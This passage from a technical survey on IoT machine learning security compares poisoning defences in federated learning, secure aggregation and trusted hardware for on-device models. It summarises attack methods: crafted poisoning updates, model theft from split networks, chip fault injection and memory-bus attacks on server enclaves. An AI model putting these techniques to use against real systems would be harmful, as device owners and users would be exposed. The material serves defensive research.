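The rules add work on the server but none on the devices. With 100 clients, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates. For a model with a million weights, that takes about five billion squared differences, compared with 100 million additions for averaging. When Zhang and colleagues timed the rules on a small digit classifier, the median, Krum and similar statistical methods took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging. Averaging such a small model is so quick that this slowdown hardly matters. But DeepSight, which analyses each client's model in detail, took 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

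Memory can matter more if a gateway does the aggregation. To compute an average, the gateway can add each update to a running total and then delete the update. For the median or Krum, it has to keep all the updates until the last one arrives. For a model with a million 32-bit weights, 100 updates take up 400 MB, which fits on a gateway with 16 GB of memory, but 5,000 updates take up 20 GB.

### Honest devices with unusual data

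In a mixed fleet, an update of 5 might come from an attacker or from the only client that monitors a fan instead of a pump. Taking the median discards the update in both cases, so the shared model may never learn to recognise the sound of a failing fan.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports this loss on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients holding non-IID data. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9% because it keeps one client's update per round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which keeps several, reached 86.2%.

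Uneven data can ruin plain averaging even without an attacker. In *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems*, Gad, Fadlullah and Fouda (2025) trained an intrusion detector on traffic from a network of 105 IoT devices. When they spread the traffic evenly over five clients, averaging reached 86.3% accuracy. When each of seven clients held a different category of attack, its accuracy was only 28.9%. FedProx, which penalises clients for moving their weights far from the shared model, reached 71.9% on the uneven data. An operator therefore can't conclude from a federated model's failure alone that somebody has poisoned it.

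Uneven data also give attackers somewhere to hide. In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers stay within the normal spread of honest updates. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the 80 honest values for one weight follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. All the attackers send $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ chosen so that 31 honest clients send even larger values:

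$$\Phi(z) = \frac{49}{80}, \qquad z \approx 0.29 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The 20 attackers and those 31 honest clients make up a majority of 51, so the median is the value the attackers sent. The server can't remove it as an outlier, because 31 honest values are more extreme.

The damage is proportional to $\sigma$. The attackers shift the median by 0.03 per round in a uniform fleet with $\sigma = 0.1$ and by 0.29 in a mixed fleet with $\sigma = 1$. They can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the honest data on the devices they control.

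### Experiments with uneven data

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. To make the data uneven, they drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the imbalance. At their setting of 0.5, many clients have few or no examples of some classes. The table shows average accuracy under attacks that manipulate the updates directly, when clients train for several passes per round.

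| Rule | MNIST, even data | MNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

On uneven (non-IID) MNIST data, trimmed mean and Krum did worse than plain averaging, and only FLTrust performed well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data. In their CIFAR-10 tests, though, the median lost less than a percentage point of accuracy and matched FLTrust. When clients took only one training step per round, accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data was 61.0% with the median and 69.3% with FLTrust.

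FLTrust's server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage that an IoT operator may lack. A company that chose federated learning because it can't collect its customers' readings would need another source of representative readings, perhaps test devices in its own building. If none of those devices monitor fans, FLTrust may give too little weight to updates from honest clients that do.

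The best rule also depends on the type of attack and on how similar the clients' data is. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested clients that added random noise to protect their privacy. It varied $\alpha$, which sets how similar their data is, from 1 (very uneven) to a million (nearly identical). On uneven data, two compromised clients were enough to keep a model trained with Multi-Krum from converging. With 15% of clients compromised, Multi-Krum worked better than trimmed mean on nearly identical data but worse on very uneven data.

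That contradicts the poor MNIST result for trimmed mean, possibly because the compromised clients in the 2025 experiments had to train on uneven data themselves, which made their updates erratic and easier to trim. Several of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark instead compute a malicious update that closely resembles the honest ones.

### Intrusion detectors for IoT networks

In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a defence for federated intrusion detection. They used traffic from nine commercial IoT devices that researchers had infected with Mirai and BASHLITE malware, and divided it among 20 simulated clients in three ways. The first split was even, with attacks making up half of each client's samples. The second used a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$ to make the mix very uneven. The third gave half of the clients only harmless traffic and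 the other half only attacks.

An auditor checks every update before the server aggregates it. It sorts the updates into clusters and measures each client's distance $D_i(t)$ from the centre of its cluster in round $t$. It also tracks how much this distance changes between rounds:

$$\Delta D_i = |D_i(t) - D_i(t-1)| .$$

An honest fan monitor's updates may always be far from those of the pump monitors, but that distance should stay fairly steady, while a device that begins to attack will show a jump. The auditor rejects updates that deviate strongly and gives less weight to those that deviate moderately. This is a sensible way to separate unusual devices from malicious ones, although an attacker who misbehaves steadily from the first round would also show little change.

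In the second version, some attackers relabelled harmless traffic as malicious. Plain averaging still classified 97.4% of the traffic correctly, and SecureDyn-FL 96.7%. Trimmed mean fell to 45.9% and FLTrust to 46.9%. Attacks make up 47% of the 170,000 samples, so a model that labelled everything an attack would score about the same. The two robust rules probably discarded or gave less weight to updates from honest clients whose mix of traffic was unusual.

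When the attackers instead multiplied their updates by a large factor, plain averaging fell to 45.1%, while SecureDyn-FL kept 97.1%. So an operator can't rely on plain averaging just because it withstood the relabelling attack.

Overall accuracy can also hide an attack. In another test, half the clients tried to make the model misclassify one type of traffic. Without the auditor, overall accuracy was still 94%, but accuracy on the targeted type was only 1.5%. The auditor raised that to 99.5%.

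This last result needs some caution. If half the clients are malicious, an operator cannot tell from the updates alone which half is honest. Soomro and colleagues train the auditor on labelled examples of honest and malicious gradients, which a real operator may not have. They also excluded attackers who collude or adapt to the defence, and ran the clients on a laptop processor. Their comparison with other IoT intrusion detectors uses synthetic training curves for those systems, drawn to match the final accuracies reported in earlier papers.

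A device can also poison a detector without a deliberate attack on the training process. Some detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag everything else. If a camera already carries malware when training starts, the model learns to treat the malware's traffic as normal. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) addresses this case in a simulation with 100 clients. Some of the clients hold a mixture of normal and malicious traffic, but they still follow the training procedure correctly.

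### Secure aggregation hides the outliers

The server needs access to individual updates to apply the median or Krum, but those updates can reveal the clients' data. Under plain averaging, Soomro and colleagues reconstructed clients' inputs from their updates with a similarity of 0.78 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The researchers could also tell with 82% accuracy whether a given sample had been in the training data.

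Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. For the five updates at the start of this section, the server receives only the sum, 54.0. It can calculate the average of 10.8, but not the median of 1.0, and it can't detect that one client sent 50.

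One option is to divide the clients into random groups and use secure aggregation within each group. The server then receives only the group averages and applies a robust rule to them. However, one attacker can spoil a whole group's average. With 100 clients, Krum tolerates 48 attackers when applied to individual updates, but only 8 when applied to the averages of 20 groups of five. Zhang and colleagues tested such grouping, called bucketing, as a defence for uneven data, though without encryption. Bucketing with Krum had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences in their benchmark.

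Another approach lets the server compute with encrypted updates. Additively homomorphic encryption allows it to add updates without decrypting them, and more elaborate schemes also compare their directions. Several of these schemes split the work between two servers, which protects the updates only if the servers don't collude. ShieldFL uses encrypted comparisons, but in Soomro and colleagues' relabelling test it fell to 47.0%, no better than FLTrust. Encryption protects clients' privacy but doesn't make the comparison fairer to unusual devices.

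SecureDyn-FL combines encryption with its auditor. Reconstructions from the encrypted updates had a similarity of 0.07 to the originals, and guesses about the training data were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. But the security proof assumes that no single party knows every client's keys, and in the protocol the auditor generates them all. If the auditor holds the keys, the clients have to trust it instead of the server.

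Encryption also makes updates much larger. SecureDyn-FL uses a variant of ElGamal encryption, which turns each value into two large numbers. If each number has 2,048 bits, an encrypted weight takes up 512 bytes instead of 4. A million weights encrypted one by one would take up 512 MB, and each upload would last four and a half hours at 250 kilobits per second. Soomro and colleagues shrink the updates by pruning and quantising them before encryption, and other schemes pack several weights into one ciphertext. Even so, Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, consider heavy cryptography and repeated secure rounds too demanding for the limited energy and computing power of edge devices.

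A limit on the length of each update is easier to combine with encryption than the median or Krum is, because the server doesn't have to compare clients with one another. A client could in principle attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit, though the proof takes extra computation. The server could also inspect the updates inside trusted hardware, but this requires trusting the maker of the processor.

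### How many devices can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning has exaggerated the danger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to employ engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the real app, and could make more money by using the same access to steal passwords.

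They consider it realistic for at most 0.1% of devices to be compromised for data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only a device's training data. For model poisoning, in which the attacker takes over the device and can send any update, they assume at most 0.01%. The server also picks only a few devices per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, a malicious device takes part in about one round in 200.

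Under these assumptions, plain averaging survived. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. (For handwritten characters, the paper gives inconsistent figures for model poisoning, a loss of ten points in the introduction and about two in the results.)

A simple limit on length, called norm-bounding, protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. If an update is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks it to that length:

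$$g_i \leftarrow g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}\Big).$$

With $\tau = 2$, the attacker's 50 becomes 2, and the average of the five updates is 1.2. The honest fan monitor's update of 5 would also shrink to 2, but it would still be included in the average. Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as averaging, and the server can process the updates one at a time. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than a point in most settings. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean.

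Capping the amount of data each client may contribute also made data poisoning largely ineffective. The cap is easy to add to federated averaging, which otherwise gives more weight to clients that report more data, whether or not the report is true.

Later work partly supports the argument. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), data poisoning by up to 5% of clients barely affected accuracy. Even 40% of clients did little harm if each poisoned only a quarter of its samples.

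Other replies look for attacks that work under the stricter assumptions. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed for realistic settings. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes real devices that an attacker has taken over from fake clients that the attacker registers. Fake clients are cheaper but have no real data. In the paper's intermediate case, the attacker compromises a few devices, trains a generative model on their data and uses the model's synthetic data to design a stronger attack.

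Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only attacks that lower general accuracy, so their results don't show that a backdoor would fail. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that aim for particular wrong answers, using uneven MNIST data. The attacks' average success rate was 76% with plain averaging, 50% with the median and 14% with FLTrust. These attacks are more worrying for an intrusion detector, since a criminal would rather have it ignore one type of malware than make it unreliable overall.

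The low attacker shares may not hold for IoT devices either. Phones get regular updates and run protected operating systems, whereas many IoT devices run the same unpatched firmware for years. If ten thousand water meters share one flaw that can be exploited remotely, an attacker may be able to compromise all of them with little more effort than compromising one. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave fake accounts to other security measures and treat large botnets as too expensive, but the Mirai botnet of 2016 consisted of IoT devices.

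In a small fleet of 20 gateways that train together, a single compromised one is 5% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such small groups because they have in mind banks and hospitals, which have contracts and professionally maintained software. Some factories meet that standard, but gateways in private homes don't.

For a large fleet with varied hardware and secure registration, norm-bounding and a data cap are a reasonable minimum against attacks on general accuracy. For a uniform fleet, the share of devices that run the same firmware is a better worst-case estimate of the compromised share than 0.1%. If that estimate exceeds half, the median, trimmed mean and Krum no longer have guarantees, and the operator needs trusted reference data or proof that each client runs unmodified software.

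### Sleeping devices and unreliable networks

Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *IEEE Access* to judge whether poisoning defences are practical in federated IoT systems. They sorted the defences into standalone, hybrid and multi-combined approaches and found that researchers clearly prefer hybrids, which mix protection methods. They also found a wide gap between experiments and real IoT networks, with weaknesses in both the attackers that studies assume and the way they measure success. According to a summary by their own group, DIPPER Lab, many defences assume uniform devices and perfect network conditions.

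Attackers make up a larger share of a training round when honest devices are offline. Suppose an operator sets a trimmed mean to tolerate 20 attackers among 100 clients, but 60 of the 80 honest devices are asleep or out of range in one round. All 20 attackers stay online, so they make up half of the 40 clients that reply, and no rule that needs an honest majority can protect the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that honest and compromised clients drop out equally often, but an attacker who controls a device can keep it awake. The server should therefore skip a round if too few clients reply, even though this slows training.

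Random selection can have the same effect. If 20% of a large fleet is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, attackers will hold at least half the places in about 3% of rounds. Picking more clients makes this less likely but increases total traffic.

### The amount of data each client sends

Robust aggregation doesn't change how much the clients send, but federated training can exceed a small device's communication budget. A model with a million 32-bit weights takes up 4 MB. In every round, a client downloads the model and uploads an update of the same size, so each client transfers 800 MB over 100 rounds.

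At 250 kilobits per second, those transfers would keep the radio on for more than seven hours. On the nRF54L15, this would use roughly 320 joules, or about an eighth of a typical coin cell, not counting computation. The chip also couldn't store the model with 32-bit values. Sending 8-bit values would reduce the total to 200 MB. If the server also picked only a tenth of the clients in each round, the average client would transfer 20 MB. A gateway with a wired connection can usually handle the full 800 MB.

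A smaller model reduces the traffic most directly. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*, trained an intrusion detector with four simulated clients over 80 rounds and then compressed it for microcontrollers. Training was unstable at first. With a fixed learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step, the model had 93.5% accuracy but detected only 46.7% of attacks. Accuracy was high because most of the traffic it classified was harmless.

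They fixed this with a loss that gives more weight to difficult examples and a learning rate $\eta_t$ that the server lowers gradually over the $T$ rounds:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\Big(1+\cos\frac{t\pi}{T}\Big).$$

Large training steps at the start let the model learn quickly, and small steps at the end keep it from jumping back and forth between the clients' different solutions. With this schedule, the share of attacks detected rose to 93.85%. It adds no computation on the devices, so it is worth trying before remedies that need more.

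Park and colleagues then compressed the model from 780 KB to 63.5 KB by training a smaller student network, pruning it and quantising it. In further tests of 48 combinations of these methods, a 38 KB version reached 99.2% accuracy. Compared with quantising only after training, having clients simulate the rounding during federated training raised accuracy from 93.5% to 95.8% at 14 KB but slightly lowered it at 38 KB.

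Most of this compression happens after federated training, so it helps the device store and run the model but doesn't shrink the updates. If the clients exchange the full 780 KB model in both directions for 80 rounds, each transfers about 125 MB. Training a 38 KB model from the start would reduce that to about 6 MB, but Park and colleagues' small models learned from the large one and might be less accurate without it.

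Park and colleagues do not show whether the compressed model is secure. They announce an FGSM test in their introduction but report no results from it, and they leave adversarial training and PGD tests to future work. They also plan to measure delay, memory and energy on a real ESP32, so the reported fall in prediction time from 1.89 to 0.48 milliseconds was probably not measured on that chip.

None of the four clients was malicious, and the server used a form of plain averaging. In a real group of four, one compromised gateway would make up a quarter of the clients. The median could tolerate it, but Krum would need at least five clients.

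## What does trusted hardware protect, and at what cost?

Robust models and detectors are software, so an attacker who takes over a device can replace them. Trusted hardware makes that harder.

Trusted hardware can't make the model's answers right, though. If a printed patch causes a door lock's camera to misidentify a stranger as the owner, the door will still open, and the hardware can prove only that the approved model gave the answer.

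The table lists the main mechanisms, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Mechanism | What it isolates or proves | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | only signed software can start | all four tiers, except many cheap or old microcontrollers |
| Key from chip variation | the device's identity, without a stored key | some microcontrollers and security chips |
| Remote attestation | which software a device has installed | any tier with a hardware-protected key, most often servers |
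| TrustZone-M | part of a microcontroller's memory and peripherals | newer Arm microcontrollers |
| TrustZone-A | a small secure system beside Linux or Android | Arm-based edge devices and gateways |
| SGX, TDX and SEV | one program, or a whole virtual machine | cloud servers |

### Secure boot

Secure boot starts from a root of trust, a small part of the chip that software can't change and that all later checks rely on. It typically consists of start-up code in read-only memory and a public key $pk$ in memory that the manufacturer can write only once. The manufacturer signs each firmware version $F$ with the matching private key. At every start, the chip calculates a hash $h(F)$, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes, and checks the signature $\sigma$:

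$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(pk,\, h(F),\, \sigma\big) = \text{valid}.$$

If the firmware fails its signature check, the chip doesn't run it. When the signed firmware includes the model's weights, an attacker can't install a backdoored model by rewriting the storage.

The signature check runs only at start-up, so it adds no delay or energy to a prediction. It also misses anything that happens later, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running firmware keeps control until the next restart and can then use the same bug again. An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip needs a counter to reject earlier versions.

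### Keys from chip variation

A device needs its own secret key to prove its identity. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (2025) lists physical unclonable functions as a way to authenticate devices. These functions derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. For example, when a chip powers on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells tend to settle at the same value each time. The chip can rebuild its key from these values at every start, so the key isn't stored while the power is off.

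The cells are noisy, though. If each one differs from its usual value 5% of the time, a 128-bit key read from 128 cells would be correct in only 0.14% of starts. If each bit were instead set by a majority vote of 15 cells, the key would be wrong about once in 43,000 starts. This takes only 240 bytes of memory. However, the manufacturer has to register every chip and allow for the effects of temperature and ageing on the cells.

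### Remote attestation

Remote attestation uses such a key to convince a distant computer, the verifier:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The root of trust calculates a hash of the installed software and signs it together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved versions.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. A 32-byte number, a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature together take about 4 milliseconds to send at 250 kilobits per second, so the exchange needs little radio time.

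Attestation shows what a device has installed, but not what it does afterwards. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an extension called proof of execution. The root of trust signs a result only if the approved function has run to the end without interference, so malware can't substitute an invented prediction.

### Running a network on a microcontroller with TrustZone

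TrustZone-M divides a microcontroller's memory and peripherals between a secure and a normal world. Code in the normal world can't read secure memory and can enter the secure world only at approved points. Developers usually put keys and start-up checks in the secure world and most other software outside. The two worlds share a processor core, so a neural network should run about equally fast in either. However, the secure world often has too little memory to hold one.

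Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *IP Protection in TinyML*, ran whole models in the secure world of an STM32L562, a microcontroller with 256 KB of working memory. Their system runs one layer at a time and keeps weights that don't fit on the chip in encrypted form on an SD card. It also moves the boundary between the two worlds as tasks take turns. If the secure world holds $N$ kilobytes but may keep only $C$ while another task runs, the system has to encrypt and move out

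$$\max(N - C,\, 0).$$

Suppose the network occupies 200 KB and a radio task needs 100 KB. The secure world can keep 156 KB of the network, so the other 44 KB are written to the card and read back later.

An optimiser on a PC looks for the memory sizes that give the shortest delay, and can shrink the network as long as its accuracy stays above a chosen limit. Across seven benchmark models, this cut the extra time needed for protection by an average of 40%.

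Kiri and colleagues avoid this swapping. Their STM32L552 microcontroller has 64 KB of secure working memory and 192 KB of normal working memory. Their image classifier takes up 76 KB, so it doesn't fit in the secure part. Instead, a short control program in the secure world locks a region of normal memory, and the classifier runs there, out of reach of other software.

A single flaw in the secure world could expose the stored keys, so the network's code stays out of it. Running the classifier in the secure world would have required 34,865 lines of trusted code, compared with 1,523 for the control program. AI agents probably make such flaws quicker to find, so a smaller program is worth having.

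Kiri and colleagues report that protection adds 0.83 milliseconds to each prediction, or 0.07%. This figure leaves out the other steps:

| Step | When it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check the user's authorisation | once per session | 457 ms |
| Decrypt the protected layers | once per session | 77 ms |
| Make a prediction | every time | 1,162 ms |
| Sign the proof | every time, if the recipient wants one | 230 ms |
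| Erase the protected memory | once per session | 3 ms |

A session with one signed prediction takes 1,928 milliseconds, 66% longer than an unprotected prediction. When a session includes 100 predictions, each takes about 1,398 milliseconds on average, 20% longer than an unprotected one, and signing accounts for nearly all of the extra time. Kiri and colleagues give no energy figures, but if the chip's power draw stays constant, energy use rises by the same percentages.

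The model's owner can also limit the number of predictions to stop an attacker from copying the model through queries. This works well for a water meter that makes one prediction a day, because the 50,000 queries in Huckelberry and colleagues' attack would take 137 years. A camera that classifies one picture a second needs a limit of at least 86,400 predictions a day, so an attacker could make all 50,000 queries in 14 hours.

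A proof of execution would not expose the imitation camera in that attack either, because the proof covers only what happens between the chip's input and the result.

### Splitting a network on larger processors

Edge devices have more memory, but TrustZone usually gets only a small part of it. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) used a HiKey 960, a board comparable to a phone, with 4 GB of memory. Its secure world had 16 MB, of which the network could use 14 MB. ResNet-18's weights alone take up 45 MB at 32 bits each.

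Mo and colleagues therefore ran the first layers of their networks in the normal world and the last ones in TrustZone. They wanted to prevent membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular example was in the training data, and the last layers leak the most information about this.

Shielding only the last layer increased processor time by about 3% and power draw by about 3%, so energy per prediction rose by roughly 6%. When they put as many layers as possible in TrustZone, a single prediction took up to ten times as much processor time. Much of this was for starting the secure program and reserving memory, which later predictions don't have to repeat. (The paper's summary mentions an overhead of up to 10%, but that is for training.)

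The secure world often can't use the GPU either. *TEE-X* (2026) runs large vision models in TrustZone on one 2.2 GHz processor core, because using the GPU could expose the weights. It recovers some speed with instructions that process several numbers at once.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown for a fully shielded model at up to 50 times. They also cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times as slowly as a GPU. If a share $q$ of the computation runs inside the TEE, a prediction takes about

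$$1 + 29\,q$$

times as long, not counting transfers. With 1% of the work inside, the factor is 1.3, and with 39% it is 12. A microcontroller without a GPU has no such speed to lose, which is why the overhead Kiri and colleagues measured is so much smaller.

### What the unshielded layers reveal

A split model is safe only if the exposed layers are of little use to a thief. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of splitting with an attack that uses public models:

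1. Work out the network's architecture and download a public model of the same type.
2. Replace its layers with the exposed ones from the device.
3. Query the device with a few pictures, fewer than 1% of the training set, and train the combined model on the answers.

The next table gives the stolen model's accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the stolen model's average accuracy over 12 model-dataset combinations, as a multiple of the accuracy the thief reached when the TEE shielded the whole model.

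| Part inside the TEE | Accuracy of the stolen ResNet-18 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

An attacker could steal almost as much from each of the five splits as from an unprotected model. Membership inference also succeeded against DarkneTZ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mo and colleagues had found that hiding the last layer made their attack no better than guessing, but their attacker did not use a public model to build a substitute.

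Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of computation that the TEE must do for a split to be safe, and found no general rule. For AlexNet, the TEE had to do all of the computation on two datasets and 39% on two others.

The splits fail because training on private data changes every layer, including those that later run outside. Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged outside the TEE and trains small private additions that run inside. The average multiple fell to 1.23, and the overhead was less than a tenth of that of the earlier splits at comparable security. TEESlice requires a suitable public model, which a developer can easily find for photographs but perhaps not for the vibrations of a particular pump.

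Kiri and colleagues' microcontroller design has the same weakness, because they encrypted only the last three layers and left the other half of the model readable in storage. They could probably encrypt the whole model. Decryption time grew in proportion to the amount of data, so decrypting all of it would take about 140 milliseconds per session instead of 77. The full model is 76 KB and would fit into normal memory if the activations leave enough room.

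Newer splits are faster or disguise the exposed weights better. *TensorShield* (2025) shields only the weights it identifies as critical, and reports that predictions run 5.85 times as fast as with earlier schemes and use 59% less energy. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes disguises such as shuffling the rows of a weight matrix, rescaling them and adding a mask.

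ArrowCloak, a scheme that masks, shuffles and scales the weights, has already been broken. The attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) removes the mask, matches the shuffled weights with those of the public model the developer started from, and then works out the scaling, all without any queries. A developer should therefore treat any weights outside the TEE as public.

Even full shielding only slows down an attacker who is trying to copy the model. The 19.9% in the table comes from at most a few hundred queries, and an attacker who made as many queries as Huckelberry and colleagues did would get a much better copy.

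### Faults and side channels on microcontrollers

The guarantees in Kiri et al. and Wang et al. exclude physical attacks, which is a serious gap for devices on lamp posts and in cellars. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot, TrustZone and circuits that detect disturbances. The company offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from the chip's one-time memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, four entrants had succeeded by the end of the year, and a security company hired by Raspberry Pi found a fifth attack.

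| Attack on the RP2350 | Access needed | Remedy available in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power to the one-time memory | contact with a supply pin | none for existing chips |
| Brief voltage drop during a restart | USB port and supply voltage | a permanent setting |
| Laser pulse during the signature check | back of the chip, with part of the package ground away | none for existing chips |
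| Electromagnetic pulses | a small coil on top of the chip | a setting that also disables updates over USB |
| Reading the memory with an ion beam | the chip itself, in a laboratory | storing each bit as a pair of opposite bits |

The first attack exploits a safety check. While the chip reads its security settings at start-up, it also reads a known number to make sure that the power supply is stable. Aedan Cullen cut the power just after such a check, and the chip kept reading the known number instead of its settings. When the chip interprets that number as settings, it turns on debugging and switches to a second type of processor core, after which the secret is easy to read.

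The laser attack makes the chip hash the wrong data. If that data is genuine signed firmware, the signature check succeeds and the chip starts the attacker's unsigned program.

None of the five attacks works over the internet. Marius Muench took several months to find the one that uses a voltage drop, but repeating a known attack takes less work. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five in detail. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its disturbance detectors worked and how much a laser attack would cost.

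An attacker may also need to break into only one device. If ten thousand cameras run the same model, an attacker who extracts it from one camera has the model used by all of them. Giving each camera its own keys doesn't prevent this, but it does stop the attacker from impersonating the other 9,999.

Side-channel attacks observe the chip without disturbing it. An attacker can recover a key from the chip's power consumption, the signal that Paul and Zuzak's detector uses, often with hundreds of thousands of measurements. To prevent this, the RP2350 splits each sensitive value $x$ into random parts, for example

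$$x = s_1 \oplus s_2 \oplus s_3 ,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition without carrying, bit by bit. The chip works only on the parts, each of which looks random on its own.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) offered $20,000 for a successful attack on this protection. After almost six months nobody had won, so Raspberry Pi made the task easier by switching off a second protection that randomises the order of memory accesses. The lack of a winner is encouraging but weak evidence that the protection works, since the prize may be too small to attract specialists.

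Attackers can also cause faults in the model itself. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues report in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* that a few changes to the hardware can ruin an accelerator's accuracy or make it produce a mistake the attacker has chosen. Some of these attacks need no physical tools. In Rowhammer, for example, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

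Larger processors have another weak point. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) notes that TrustZone doesn't protect the memory itself. Edge devices usually keep their data in separate memory chips, so an attacker can try to read it from the connections to the processor. A microcontroller's working memory is harder to reach because it is on the same chip as the processor.

### Attacks on server enclaves

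Trusted hardware on cloud servers encrypts memory. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV encrypts each virtual machine with its own key, as *YAVIN* (2026) explains. Intel's TDX also protects whole virtual machines. For IoT, these protections matter mainly when a server combines model updates from devices in federated learning, because they are meant to hide the updates even from the server's operator.

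In 2025, researchers broke this protection with cheap circuit boards that fit between a server's memory modules and their sockets. The attacks exploit the way the encryption works. With key $K$, the processor stores the data $m$ at address $a$ as

$$c = E_K(a, m).$$

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can tell when a value repeats.

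Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used such repetitions to steal the key that vouches for a server in attestation. In a common signature scheme, the signature $(r, s)$ on a message with hash $h$ depends on the private key $d$ and a secret number $k$ that is new each time:

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = r^{-1}(s\,k - h) \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ can therefore calculate $d$. The processor handles $k$ in small pieces and looks up one entry in a table for each piece. Chuang and colleagues recognised the entries by their ciphertexts and recovered a key from a single signature.

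An attacker with that key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. IoT devices that rely on attestation would then send their updates to a machine whose owner can read them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000, but the attacker also needs control of the operating system and physical access to the server.

A second attack, Battering RAM, uses a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. The module makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that isn't protected. Maintenance staff with brief access to the motherboard could install it.

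Owners of current servers can't expect a fix for physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures because SEV's stated protections don't cover them. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Earlier versions of SGX for PCs resisted such attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but they could protect at most 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up this resistance on servers to protect up to 1 TB.

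*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that servers in tightly guarded data centres are safer, because somebody has to install the circuit board. A company that combines updates on a machine in its own office has less of this protection than a large cloud provider.

A guarded building doesn't stop every attack, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that exploits flaws in the firmware of AMD's EPYC Milan processors to extract the secret from which they derive their attestation keys.

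### Chip prices, keys and old devices

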